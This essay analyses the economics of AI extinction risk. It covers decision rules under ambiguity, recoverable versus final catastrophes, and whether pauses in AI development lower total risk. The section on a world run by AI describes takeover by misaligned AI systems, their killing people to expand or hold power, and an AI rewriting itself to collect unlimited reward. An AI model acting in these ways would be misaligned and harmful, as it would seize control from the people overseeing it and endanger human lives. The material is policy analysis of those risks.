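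Uncertainty about a yearly hazard can raise the estimated chance of long-run survival. At a known hazard of 2 percent a year, humanity has a 45 percent chance of surviving 40 years. Suppose instead that the hazard is either zero or 4 percent, with equal probability. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance of survival rises to 60 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that no danger exists. If people care only about expected welfare, not knowing the risk is therefore not by itself a reason for extra caution.

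### Giving pessimists more weight

Many people prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered a prize for drawing a particular colour usually prefer to draw from the first urn, whether that colour is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences.

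Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed the strictest model of caution under unknown probabilities. A decision-maker lists every probability that seems possible, works out each option's expected welfare under the least favourable one, and chooses the option with the best result. A softer version puts a weight of α on the worst estimate and 1 − α on the best. The middle 90 percent of answers to the 2023 survey ranges from 0 to 70 percent, so this decision-maker acts as if the risk were α × 70 percent.

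| Benefits of AI in Jones's model | Risk cut-off | Weight on the worst estimate that rules out a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, near-log utility | 35% | Over 50% |
| Faster growth and longer lives, γ = 2 | 29% | Over 41% |
| Faster growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Over 7% |

With γ = 2 and no medical benefits, slight pessimism is enough to justify caution. In the other rows, people have to be quite pessimistic. Someone minimising their greatest possible regret would weight both ends of the range equally, and would be almost indifferent if their utility were near-log.

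Another rule, by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005), uses all the estimates instead of only the extremes. The decision-maker calculates expected welfare under each estimate and averages a curved function of the results, so that bad results count for more. If the function is a logarithm, equally weighted estimates of 1 and 25 percent count as 13.8 percent, barely above their ordinary average of 13. Equally weighted estimates of 0 and 70 percent count as 45 percent instead of 35. Under this rule, ambiguity aversion matters a lot only if people take some very high estimates seriously.

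A more basic problem with the worst-case rule is that one person's estimate can decide the outcome. If Yudkowsky's 95 percent is included, no launch is acceptable unless AI would make the future 20 times as valuable, but that threshold falls sharply if his estimate is removed. In *Robust Social Planning* (2025), the economist Florian Mudekereza proves a related result about policy in general. A utilitarian planner who worries that everybody's beliefs may be wrong ends up adopting one person's beliefs instead of combining them. Even the worst case does not always favour caution. Bostrom's person-affecting model has a cut-off of 97 percent, so it would still permit a launch at a 95 percent risk.

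### Precaution only against catastrophes

Governments often express caution as a precautionary principle. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own. Banning a drug, for example, may harm patients as much as approving it. He defends a narrower principle, that when the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign reliable probabilities, they should be willing to pay something extra to eliminate it, much as people buy insurance. In his view, they should still consider what the precaution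 costs and what dangers it creates.

Sunstein draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who uses conditions from John Rawls to say when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, the worst outcome must be unacceptable, and people must care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Gardiner adds that the danger must be realistic.

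AI extinction meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on what AI would bring. With γ = 2, a much higher income would add so little to an average American's wellbeing that they could do without it. A cure for ageing would matter far more, especially to someone who is 80. The narrow principle supports caution if AI would mainly make comfortable people richer, but gives much weaker support if it would save their lives. It also doesn't specify how much extra to give up for safety.

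### Can the expected loss be infinite?

Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" (2009) seems to imply that caution is worth any price. Weitzman was writing about climate change, but his argument covers any catastrophe whose severity people have to estimate from limited evidence.

Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, and let y = ln c. For γ above 1, Weitzman uses the same family of utility functions as Jones but without the constant ū, so wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then proportional to the average value of

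c^(1−γ) = e^(−(γ−1)y).

If y follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with known mean μ and variance σ², this average is

e^(−(γ−1)μ + (γ−1)²σ²/2),

which is finite. Disasters that are twice as deep on the logarithmic scale are so much rarer that they add almost nothing.

But nobody knows σ. People estimate it from a limited number of observations, so they have to average over all the values it might have. With the standard prior beliefs that Weitzman assumes, this turns the normal distribution into a fat-tailed Student t-distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls only as a power of y. The loss grows exponentially as y falls, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average loss is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

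In a simpler example, γ = 2, so each halving of consumption doubles the loss, and the chance of falling by n halvings is proportional to 1/n⁴. In arbitrary units, ten halvings add 0.1 to the expected loss, 20 add 6.6 and 30 add about 1,300. The sum grows without limit, and the least likely outcomes account for most of it.

Weitzman states the result as the value today of one certain unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite in the same way. Taken literally, this implies that people should give up almost everything they have now to guarantee themselves a little consumption in the future.

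William Nordhaus (2011) replied that the theorem requires both fat tails and preferences under which either wellbeing or the value of an extra dollar changes without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost any amount to remove an arbitrarily small chance of having nothing. Real people and governments do not behave like that; drivers, for example, accept a small risk of death to save a few minutes.

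Weitzman's result becomes finite if survival is given a finite value. In Jones's model, when γ = 2, each person would lose 6 units of wellbeing a year to extinction, so a 1 percent risk of extinction is an expected loss of 0.06 units a year. Weitzman knew that a finite value would have this effect, but he argued that the answer would then depend heavily on that value, which nobody can estimate well.

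Growiec and Prettner's very strict limit for γ = 2 depends on the minimum consumption at which they set wellbeing to zero. Halving that minimum would halve the tolerated risk, while Jones's calibration allows a risk thousands of times as high as theirs. The finite version of the theorem therefore requires a halt to AI only if some further argument supports a very high value of life.

Infinite values can also favour the gamble, as they did for Jones's planner with log utility and infinite consumption. If someone assigns infinite value to both survival and the benefits of AI, comparing them means subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite result.

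### Delay can be dangerous too

The main objection to all these forms of caution is that they can apply to delaying AI as well as to launching it. During a delay, humanity might be destroyed by a pandemic or war that AI might have prevented. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both launching and waiting, so a rule based only on the worst outcome cannot be used to choose between them, and a principle of avoiding catastrophe rules out both.

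People still need probabilities, however rough, to weigh the danger of AI against the dangers it might prevent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if AI progress is rapid, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10 percent. That leaves roughly five percentage points for everything else. The AI risk is only 2 percent if progress is slow, so rapid progress adds eight points. On these figures, rapid AI would increase the total danger even if it eliminated every other catastrophe. The comparison is crude, since medians do not add up exactly and the catastrophes need not cause extinction, but it shows that one uncertain danger can be more likely than another.

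### Why dangers cannot be valued one at a time

In *Averting Catastrophes: The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck ask which catastrophes society should prevent when it faces several kinds. In their model, catastrophes of each kind arrive at random and permanently cut consumption. Society can eliminate any kind by giving up a fixed share of consumption forever.

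Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up to remove one danger while the others remain. For γ above 1, the benefit of removing it is

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1.

The benefits of removing several dangers add up, but the shares of consumption people would give up to remove them do not. Suppose γ is 2, and people would give up 20 percent of consumption to remove either the danger of a pandemic alone or an equally bad danger from AI alone. The benefit B of removing each danger is 0.25, so the benefit of removing both is 0.5, for which people would give up 33 percent of consumption, not 40.

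Now suppose that removing either danger costs 18 percent. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would give up 20 percent to remove that danger. But society should carry out only one of them. Once the first danger is gone, the future is less bleak, and people would give up only 16.7 percent of what they have left to remove the second. Economists who analyse AI and pandemics separately could therefore recommend an expensive safety programme for each, even though running both would be worse than running only one.

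In this model, removing one danger is worth more to people when they also face a second. They would give up 16.7 percent to remove a danger if it were the only one, and 20 percent to remove it if there were two, because another loss would hurt more if they might already be poor.

The effect reverses with extinction. Suppose AI carries a 10 percent extinction risk, and there is a separate 50 percent chance that a pandemic will kill everyone soon afterwards. Removing the AI risk raises humanity's chance of surviving both from 45 to 50 percent, a gain of five points instead of the ten it would bring without the pandemic. Growiec and Prettner's separate paper on this problem, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), states in its subtitle that acknowledging extinction risk "reduces the incentive to prevent it". Someone who adds pandemics to the case for delaying AI therefore needs to know whether those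 pandemics would leave survivors.

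## Which losses could be recovered?

The case for delay often rests on the idea that extinction is final, while people can make up lost growth later. But some AI catastrophes would leave survivors who might rebuild, and some delays might never end.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

| Catastrophe | Who or what survives | Could humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | No |
| Permanent loss of human control | Perhaps most people, but AI systems make the important decisions | No, unless the AI fails or gives up control |
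| Collapse with survivors | Some people, without working industry or government | Perhaps, over decades or centuries |
| Contained disaster | Most people and institutions | Yes, except for those who died |

The philosopher Toby Ord counts all the unrecoverable outcomes as existential catastrophes. He worries about both extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at very roughly one in six. Growiec and Prettner report that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of this, but they describe the whole figure as the probability of human extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe.

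Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom alongside extinction. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. In one of their scenarios, however, the AI stops working some time after the takeover, perhaps because it has modified itself to collect unlimited rewards without doing anything. People would be free again, but they would depend on factories and computers they could not operate or repair. They might have to start again with primitive technology amid violent conflict.

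### Would survivors rebuild?

Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. She may have spent more time on this than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. She considers three disasters.

| Initial deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Her judgment of extinction |
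|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

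She is optimistic mainly because survivors would have time to learn. In the mildest case, stored food and other supplies would last some of them one to ten years. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and tools they need. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people.

Survivors would also live in many separate groups, and a drought or an epidemic that destroyed one might not reach the others. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all the groups die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same risk for each, the chance that all die out is 45 percent.

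History also gives some reason for doubt. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers became stranded in the Arctic and died because they did not know how to hunt there as the local Inuit did. She thinks four billion people could keep at least some regions running, but some of the experts she mentions are more pessimistic. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about restarting civilization, and several academics at Princeton think civilization would probably collapse if half of humanity, or even less, died, because modern supply systems are so interconnected. Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and she spent only five to ten hours on how people would survive the first years without food, water and power systems.

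Her optimism is about survival, not recovery. She leaves out the possibility that technology never advances again, that survivors end up in a permanent dystopia, or that a second disaster kills them. William MacAskill, who advised her on the project, worries in *What We Owe the Future* that it would be harder to industrialise again if earlier generations had burned the easily accessible coal.

Her cases also fit some AI disasters better than others. A pandemic that someone designed with AI, or a nuclear war that AI set off, would eventually end, and scattered groups could start to rebuild. A hostile AI that was still running could look for survivors and attack every group at once. The groups' fates would no longer be independent, so having many of them would give much less protection.

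### Losing almost everyone, or everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because survivors of the first could eventually rebuild, whereas extinction would also mean the loss of every future generation.

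Jones makes almost the reverse assumption when he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of 10 percent of people. He justifies this from the individual's point of view, but it also holds for future generations in his one-off model. Births in that model are a fixed share of the population, so the population never recovers from a loss. If 99 percent of people died, every later year would have 99 percent fewer people than otherwise, and killing the remaining 1 percent would remove only the last hundredth of the future population.

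The next table allows for recovery. In the second column, 99 percent of people die, and the population then grows by 2 percent a year until it returns to its old size after 230 years. Wellbeing per person stays the same. In the third column, nobody dies but consumption falls by 90 percent, then grows by 2 percent a year and returns to its old level after 115 years. The third column uses Jones's utility function with γ = 2. Neither column includes benefits from AI.

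| Effective discount rate | Future welfare lost if 99% of people die | Future welfare lost if consumption falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 58% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 6% |

A disaster can therefore destroy most of the value in an economist's calculation even if humanity could recover from it. At Jones's 2 percent discount rate, the recovery comes too late to add much value. In the example, Parfit's judgment holds only if the rate is below about 0.4 percent. People who reject discounting have the strongest reason to treat extinction as far worse than collapse.

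The third column probably overstates the damage, because under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. With log utility and a 2 percent discount rate, the loss would be 33 percent.

Growiec and Prettner give another reason why a shared risk may be worse than separate ones. When some people die, the survivors can make up for the loss in population by having more children, but after extinction no one is left to do so. If 10 percent of every generation died young, for example, the others could keep the population steady by having about 11 percent more children.

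Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, using a disaster that kills 80 percent of humanity instead of 99. Most people ranked the outcomes as he expected, with no disaster best and extinction worst. The table gives the share of this group who thought that going from 80 to 100 percent was worse than going from no deaths to 80 percent.

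| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Jones acknowledges the instinct that extinction is worse than an equal individual risk of death. That instinct therefore seems weak when people picture the victims and stronger when they think about the future. The last version also tells people that the future will be excellent, so their agreement doesn't mean they expect it to be.

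*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two thirds of the Americans surveyed thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Americans still ranked preventing extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order. The median American put the risk this century at 5 percent and said it would have to reach 30 percent to become society's top priority. Both surveys covered opinions about extinction in general, not how much AI-driven growth people would give up to avoid it.

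### Is a world run by AI a total loss?

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a rough guess that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would kill about 50 percent of people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction.

The guess depends mainly on whether AI systems would care about people even slightly. If they did not care at all, they would probably kill everyone as a side effect of expanding industry, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough to prevent extinction. Redwood Research gives about a 70 percent chance that such a preference exists and has this effect. AI systems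 might still kill large numbers of people to make a takeover easier or to hold on to power afterwards.

Others find this too hopeful, or think it spreads probability too evenly across possible death tolls. A reader who replied to the notes put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that training that failed to prevent a takeover probably would not have taught them to care either. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back rather than let AI-run industry kill them.

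Redwood Research expects an AI takeover to make the future much worse even if people survive it, because humans would no longer decide how to use the resources beyond Earth. For someone who cares about those resources, a takeover that spared everyone would be nearly as bad as one that killed everyone.

The opposite view is that AI systems could be worthy successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. On the impersonal view, if AI systems could be conscious and lead good lives, their welfare would count too, and even human extinction might not destroy all the value of the future. But nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or have good lives, and a future with vast numbers of suffering AI systems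 could be worse than one with no conscious beings at all.

The person-affecting view gives a different answer because it gives no weight to AI systems that do not exist yet. On this view, a takeover matters only for its effects on people alive today. Bostrom writes that, on his assumptions, people could plausibly tolerate even a 100 percent chance of misaligned superintelligence, because many of them might survive it.

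That conclusion requires the survivors to receive the medical benefits. If half of humanity dies in a takeover and the rest live the 40 years they would have had anyway, Bostrom's cut-off, the highest takeover risk at which launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching, rises only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If successful AI would add just 20 years to the average life, the cut-off rises from 33 to 50 percent. If the survivors instead lived for 1,400 years, as people would after a successful launch in Bostrom's example, launching would raise life expectancy even if a takeover were certain. But an AI that cared just enough to keep people alive might not cure their diseases.

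### Putting recovery into the cut-off

Jones's risk cut-off treats every catastrophe as total. To allow for recovery, let a be the share of catastrophes that are final, and let L be the share of future welfare that the others destroy. An average catastrophe then destroys

a + (1 − a) × L

of the future. If half are final and the rest cost a fifth of future welfare, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A probability p of catastrophe has the same effect as an extinction risk of 0.6p. Jones's cut-off of 4.9 percent for γ = 2 therefore becomes 4.9/0.6, or about 8.2 percent.

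| Share of catastrophes that are final | Future lost in the others | Cut-off, faster growth only | Cut-off, growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 4.9% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.5% | 39% |
| 50% | 20% | 8.2% | 48% |
| 25% | 80% | 5.8% | 34% |
| 25% | 20% | 12% | 73% |
| 10% | 20% | 17.5% | Any risk |

The severity of the other catastrophes matters as much as their share. If three quarters of catastrophes leave survivors who lose 80 percent of the future, the cut-off hardly changes. Redwood Research's 25 percent chance of extinction therefore equals the share of final takeovers only if survivors would later regain control or live well without it.

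Even a mild disaster can cause a large loss if it leads people to give up AI for good. With γ = 2, a world that returned to ordinary growth without any deaths would still lose 4.9 percent of the future it could have had with AI, or 29 percent if AI would also have halved mortality. A loss of only 20 percent in the last column is therefore possible only if people eventually receive at least some of the medical benefits.

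The adjustment is valid only for estimates of p that include recoverable disasters. The 10 percent median in the AI Impacts survey is for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which already excludes recoverable disasters, so multiplying it by 0.6 would subtract them twice. The adjustment makes more sense for the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates, which cover any AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people, including many that would leave most of humanity alive.

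### Can people make up lost growth?

A delay can postpone the whole path of growth without changing its shape. In Jones's one-off model, if AI arrives a year late and growth then rises from 2 to 10 percent, consumption is 7.7 percent lower at every later date than it would have been without the delay. With γ = 2, however, the gap in wellbeing almost closes, because the lost consumption matters less as everyone gets richer. The gap is 0.08 units of wellbeing per year after the first year, 0.03 after ten years and less than 0.002 after 40. With log utility, it stays at 0.08 forever.

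Suppose instead that cautious regulation lets AI start on time but permanently holds growth to 9 percent rather than 10. The table compares the losses in years of today's consumption per person, assuming AI would have gone well.

| Slowdown | γ = 1, growth only | γ = 2, growth only | γ = 2, growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives one year late | 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| AI arrives ten years late | 36 | 5.5 | 27 |
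| Growth is 9% instead of 10%, forever | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AI never arrives | 200 | 17 | 133 |

With log utility, losing one percentage point of growth forever is about as bad as a delay of almost seven years. With γ = 2, it is only slightly worse than a one-year delay. People who worry that safety rules will permanently burden the economy therefore have a much stronger case if utility is close to logarithmic. In every column, a permanent ban is 25 to 50 times as bad as a one-year delay.

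Some losses from even a short delay cannot be recovered. A person who dies a year before a cure arrives gets nothing from the growth that follows. For humanity as a whole, births can replace those who die, but on the person-affecting view they do not make up for the deaths. On that view, a one-year delay must lower extinction risk by up to 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than are lost by waiting. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the separate deaths of everyone alive would need a reduction of only 0.07 points.

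### When a pause becomes a ban

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might turn into a "de facto permaban" if governments made it permanent or kept extending it. People who feared the launch could keep postponing it, like the hesitant swimmer in his example. He thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause and why.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent is lowest if the leading company uses up its own lead on extra precautions. Such a pause ends on its own when rivals catch up, but it is also short, since Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months at most. A government moratorium can last longer than it should. Bostrom considers this less likely if officials adopt the moratorium for practical reasons than if it follows a political campaign that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement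 would leave nowhere for development to continue. The enforcement system might also help to create a global totalitarian government, which would be hard to reverse.

Governments can make a pause easier to end. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. A law with an expiry date works similarly, since development resumes unless legislators vote to extend the pause. Governments could also allow development once a system meets a safety standard, but a standard that no system could meet would amount to a ban. Bostrom also doubts that regulators could define a standard precisely enough.

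A pause that becomes permanent is a loss only if the extinction risk could have fallen below the cut-off.

### Did halted technologies come back?

A past halt in biology gives some idea of how long an AI pause might last. In 1974, biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California to discuss safety, and US guidelines followed in 1976. The research resumed, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe insulin made with the technique. The scientists had paused for a specific reason and had a clear idea of what would let them continue.

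Gene editing of human embryos for reproduction is still largely off limits, but its use to treat existing patients has gone ahead. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison and prominent scientists called for a moratorium. Researchers continued to edit patients' cells, and British regulators approved the first treatment using the CRISPR method in 2023.

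Nuclear power has recovered less consistently after halts. Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and only 14 of the 54 it had before were back in use by the end of 2024. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and has not produced nuclear power since. In the United States, no law banned new reactors, but companies started building almost none between the late 1970s and 2013. When construction resumed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the two new reactors took about seven years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate. This was partly because the industry had lost much of its experience, so a long halt can make a technology harder to restart.

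No airline has offered supersonic passenger travel since Concorde retired in 2003. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban only in 2025. The ban made supersonic aircraft less useful, but high fuel costs and low passenger numbers also deterred airlines.

These cases show that a halt can last for decades even without a worldwide ban. But they don't show how likely an AI pause is to become permanent, because they are well-known examples rather than a random sample, and people tend to forget halts that ended quickly. Some of the technologies failed partly because they were expensive and had good substitutes. Airline passengers could cross the Atlantic on flights that took a few hours longer, and power companies could burn gas. If people expected AI to bring growth of 10 percent a year or a cure for ageing, the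 pressure to resume would be much stronger. On the other hand, none of these technologies threatened to kill everyone, and an AI pause that followed a disaster might have far more determined supporters.

### How much safer must a delay make AI?

Even a small chance that a pause never ends can matter more than the pause itself. The next table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay must take off the chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile. The figures are based on the losses calculated above and a small starting risk. The third column adds a 5 percent chance that the delay becomes permanent. The last column also assumes that half of catastrophes are final and the rest destroy a fifth of the future.

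| Benefits of AI | Delay certain to end | 5% chance of a permanent ban | Same, with some recoverable catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, γ = 1 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Faster growth, γ = 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Faster growth and longer lives, γ = 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The 5 percent is illustrative, but it roughly doubles the required fall in risk in the row where γ = 2 and AI brings only growth, and more than triples it in the other two rows. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases could therefore support a one-year pause with a firm end date but reasonably oppose an open-ended one, even if both led to the same safety research in the first year.

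## Would a delay lower total risk or only move it?

People who wait for safer AI still face danger in the meantime, some of it from AI models already in use. A delay can therefore make the eventual launch safer but still raise the total risk of catastrophe. It can also fail if someone else does not wait.

### Danger per month and danger per step

State risk accumulates the longer the world stays in a condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while nuclear weapons exist. Transition risk comes once, from moving to a new condition, as when someone first runs an AI system more capable than any before it.

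Suppose that today's AI models carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, that moving to a far more capable generation carries a one-off risk of 10 percent, and that a successful move ends both dangers. Moving now carries a total risk of 10 percent. Pausing for 12 months first adds a risk of about 1.2 percent from today's models. If the pause doesn't make the move safer, the total rises to 11.1 percent. If safety research during the pause lowers the risk of the move to 8.9 percent, the total is the same as for moving now. If the research halves the risk of the move, the total falls to 6.1 percent.

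Slower development has a similar effect. Gan points out that it spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about rival countries, divides the 75 percent risk in its full-speed scenario equally between the two kinds. If a laboratory took twice as long to reach each level of capability but learned nothing more about safety, the risk would rise to 87.5 percent.

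### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous during an AI pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that because of such ongoing risks, people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If that chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast technology advances. If it does eventually fall towards zero, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. For example, if humanity has to get through a stage with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk from that stage is 9.5 percent if it takes 50 years and 4.9 percent if it takes 25. If technology stopped advancing at that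 stage, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

This does not explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer people will give up more for safety. In their second model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of that amount and give up the rest for safety. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

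where δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much danger better technology adds, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it. They assume that β is greater than α. With their illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the hazard if people go on consuming the same share. If people instead keep their old standard of living and put all the gains into safety, x halves and so does the hazard.

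At first people are poor enough to prefer extra consumption to safety, so the hazard rises. Once they are richer, extra consumption adds little to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying, so they give up a growing share of their consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have described a similar one for pollution.

The hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. In the long run its yearly rate of decline is

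g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. The table applies this formula with the same values of α and β.

| Curvature γ | Time for the hazard to halve, 2% growth | Time for the hazard to halve, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 173 years | 35 years |
| 2 | 104 years | 21 years |

With log utility the hazard also declines, but so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain.

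Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case with γ = 1.5 and 2 percent growth, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

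By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would lower the chance of survival by slightly less than 0.7 percentage points. The freeze would make up for this if it lowered the extinction risk from AI by about one percentage point. A one-year freeze would have to lower that risk by only a tenth of a point. If the assumed hazard is about right, then under this model people who care mainly about survival have little reason to oppose a short pause that makes AI safer.

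The result also applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may lower risk more than changing the pace of all research. A pause in AI capability research that lets safety research continue is selective in the same way. In another of their examples, protective measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on other technologies. Speeding up the dangerous technologies can then reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero.

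Transition risk also weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner changes the date of the danger but not its size, and people can avoid it only by stopping before the dangerous step. According to a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, speed makes things worse only if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. This could happen if nobody had time to learn from one risky experiment before starting the next. In the abstract of that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

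Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this argument the best case for thinking that high risk is temporary. According to the *Summary* of his paper, he objected that it linked danger to consumption, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The newer model links danger to technology directly, but it still assumes that one planner can buy safety for everyone whenever it is worth the price.

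### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He does not estimate how likely any of them is, and several have at least a partial remedy.

If chip production continues during a pause, AI development may jump forward when the pause ends. The table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows how large the jump could be. The final system in his 18-month scenario outperforms top human experts. The laboratory pauses at the start while its compute keeps doubling every six months, then returns to its usual division of compute.

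| Length of pause | Development time after restart | Actual delay to the final system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none |
| 12 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause would delay the final system by only five months, and people would then have less time to adapt to each new model. Regulators could prevent a jump in capabilities after the restart by limiting the share of compute that laboratories use for capability research. They could also limit the number of chips, but this would leave less compute for customers and safety research. Neither limit would stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Bostrom warns that if a pause lasted long enough, dangerous models might run on consumer hardware, which would make them impossible to govern.

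A delay might also move work to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative countries or secret projects. Followers learn partly by copying the leader, so halting the leader would slow them but not stop them. If a pause exempted national security, AI work could move into the military, where Bostrom expects less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. Including military projects would close this loophole, but governments are least willing to let rivals inspect those projects.

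How far enforcement would push the world towards totalitarianism depends on what inspectors have to watch. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. This would affect a few large companies much more than ordinary citizens. The threat to freedom grows the longer a pause lasts, because people may eventually be able to train dangerous models at home, and inspectors would then have to watch far more people.

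A pause also prolongs exposure to other dangers that advanced AI might have helped to prevent. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Altman as saying that people must either make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, so the natural risk over a century of delay would be at most about 0.01 percent. Wars and engineered pandemics are much more serious dangers. The essay points out that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth over 45 years, but that those years were hardly catastrophic. This is evidence that an economy can grow without one promising technology, but weaker evidence that people can stop an engineered pandemic without advanced AI.

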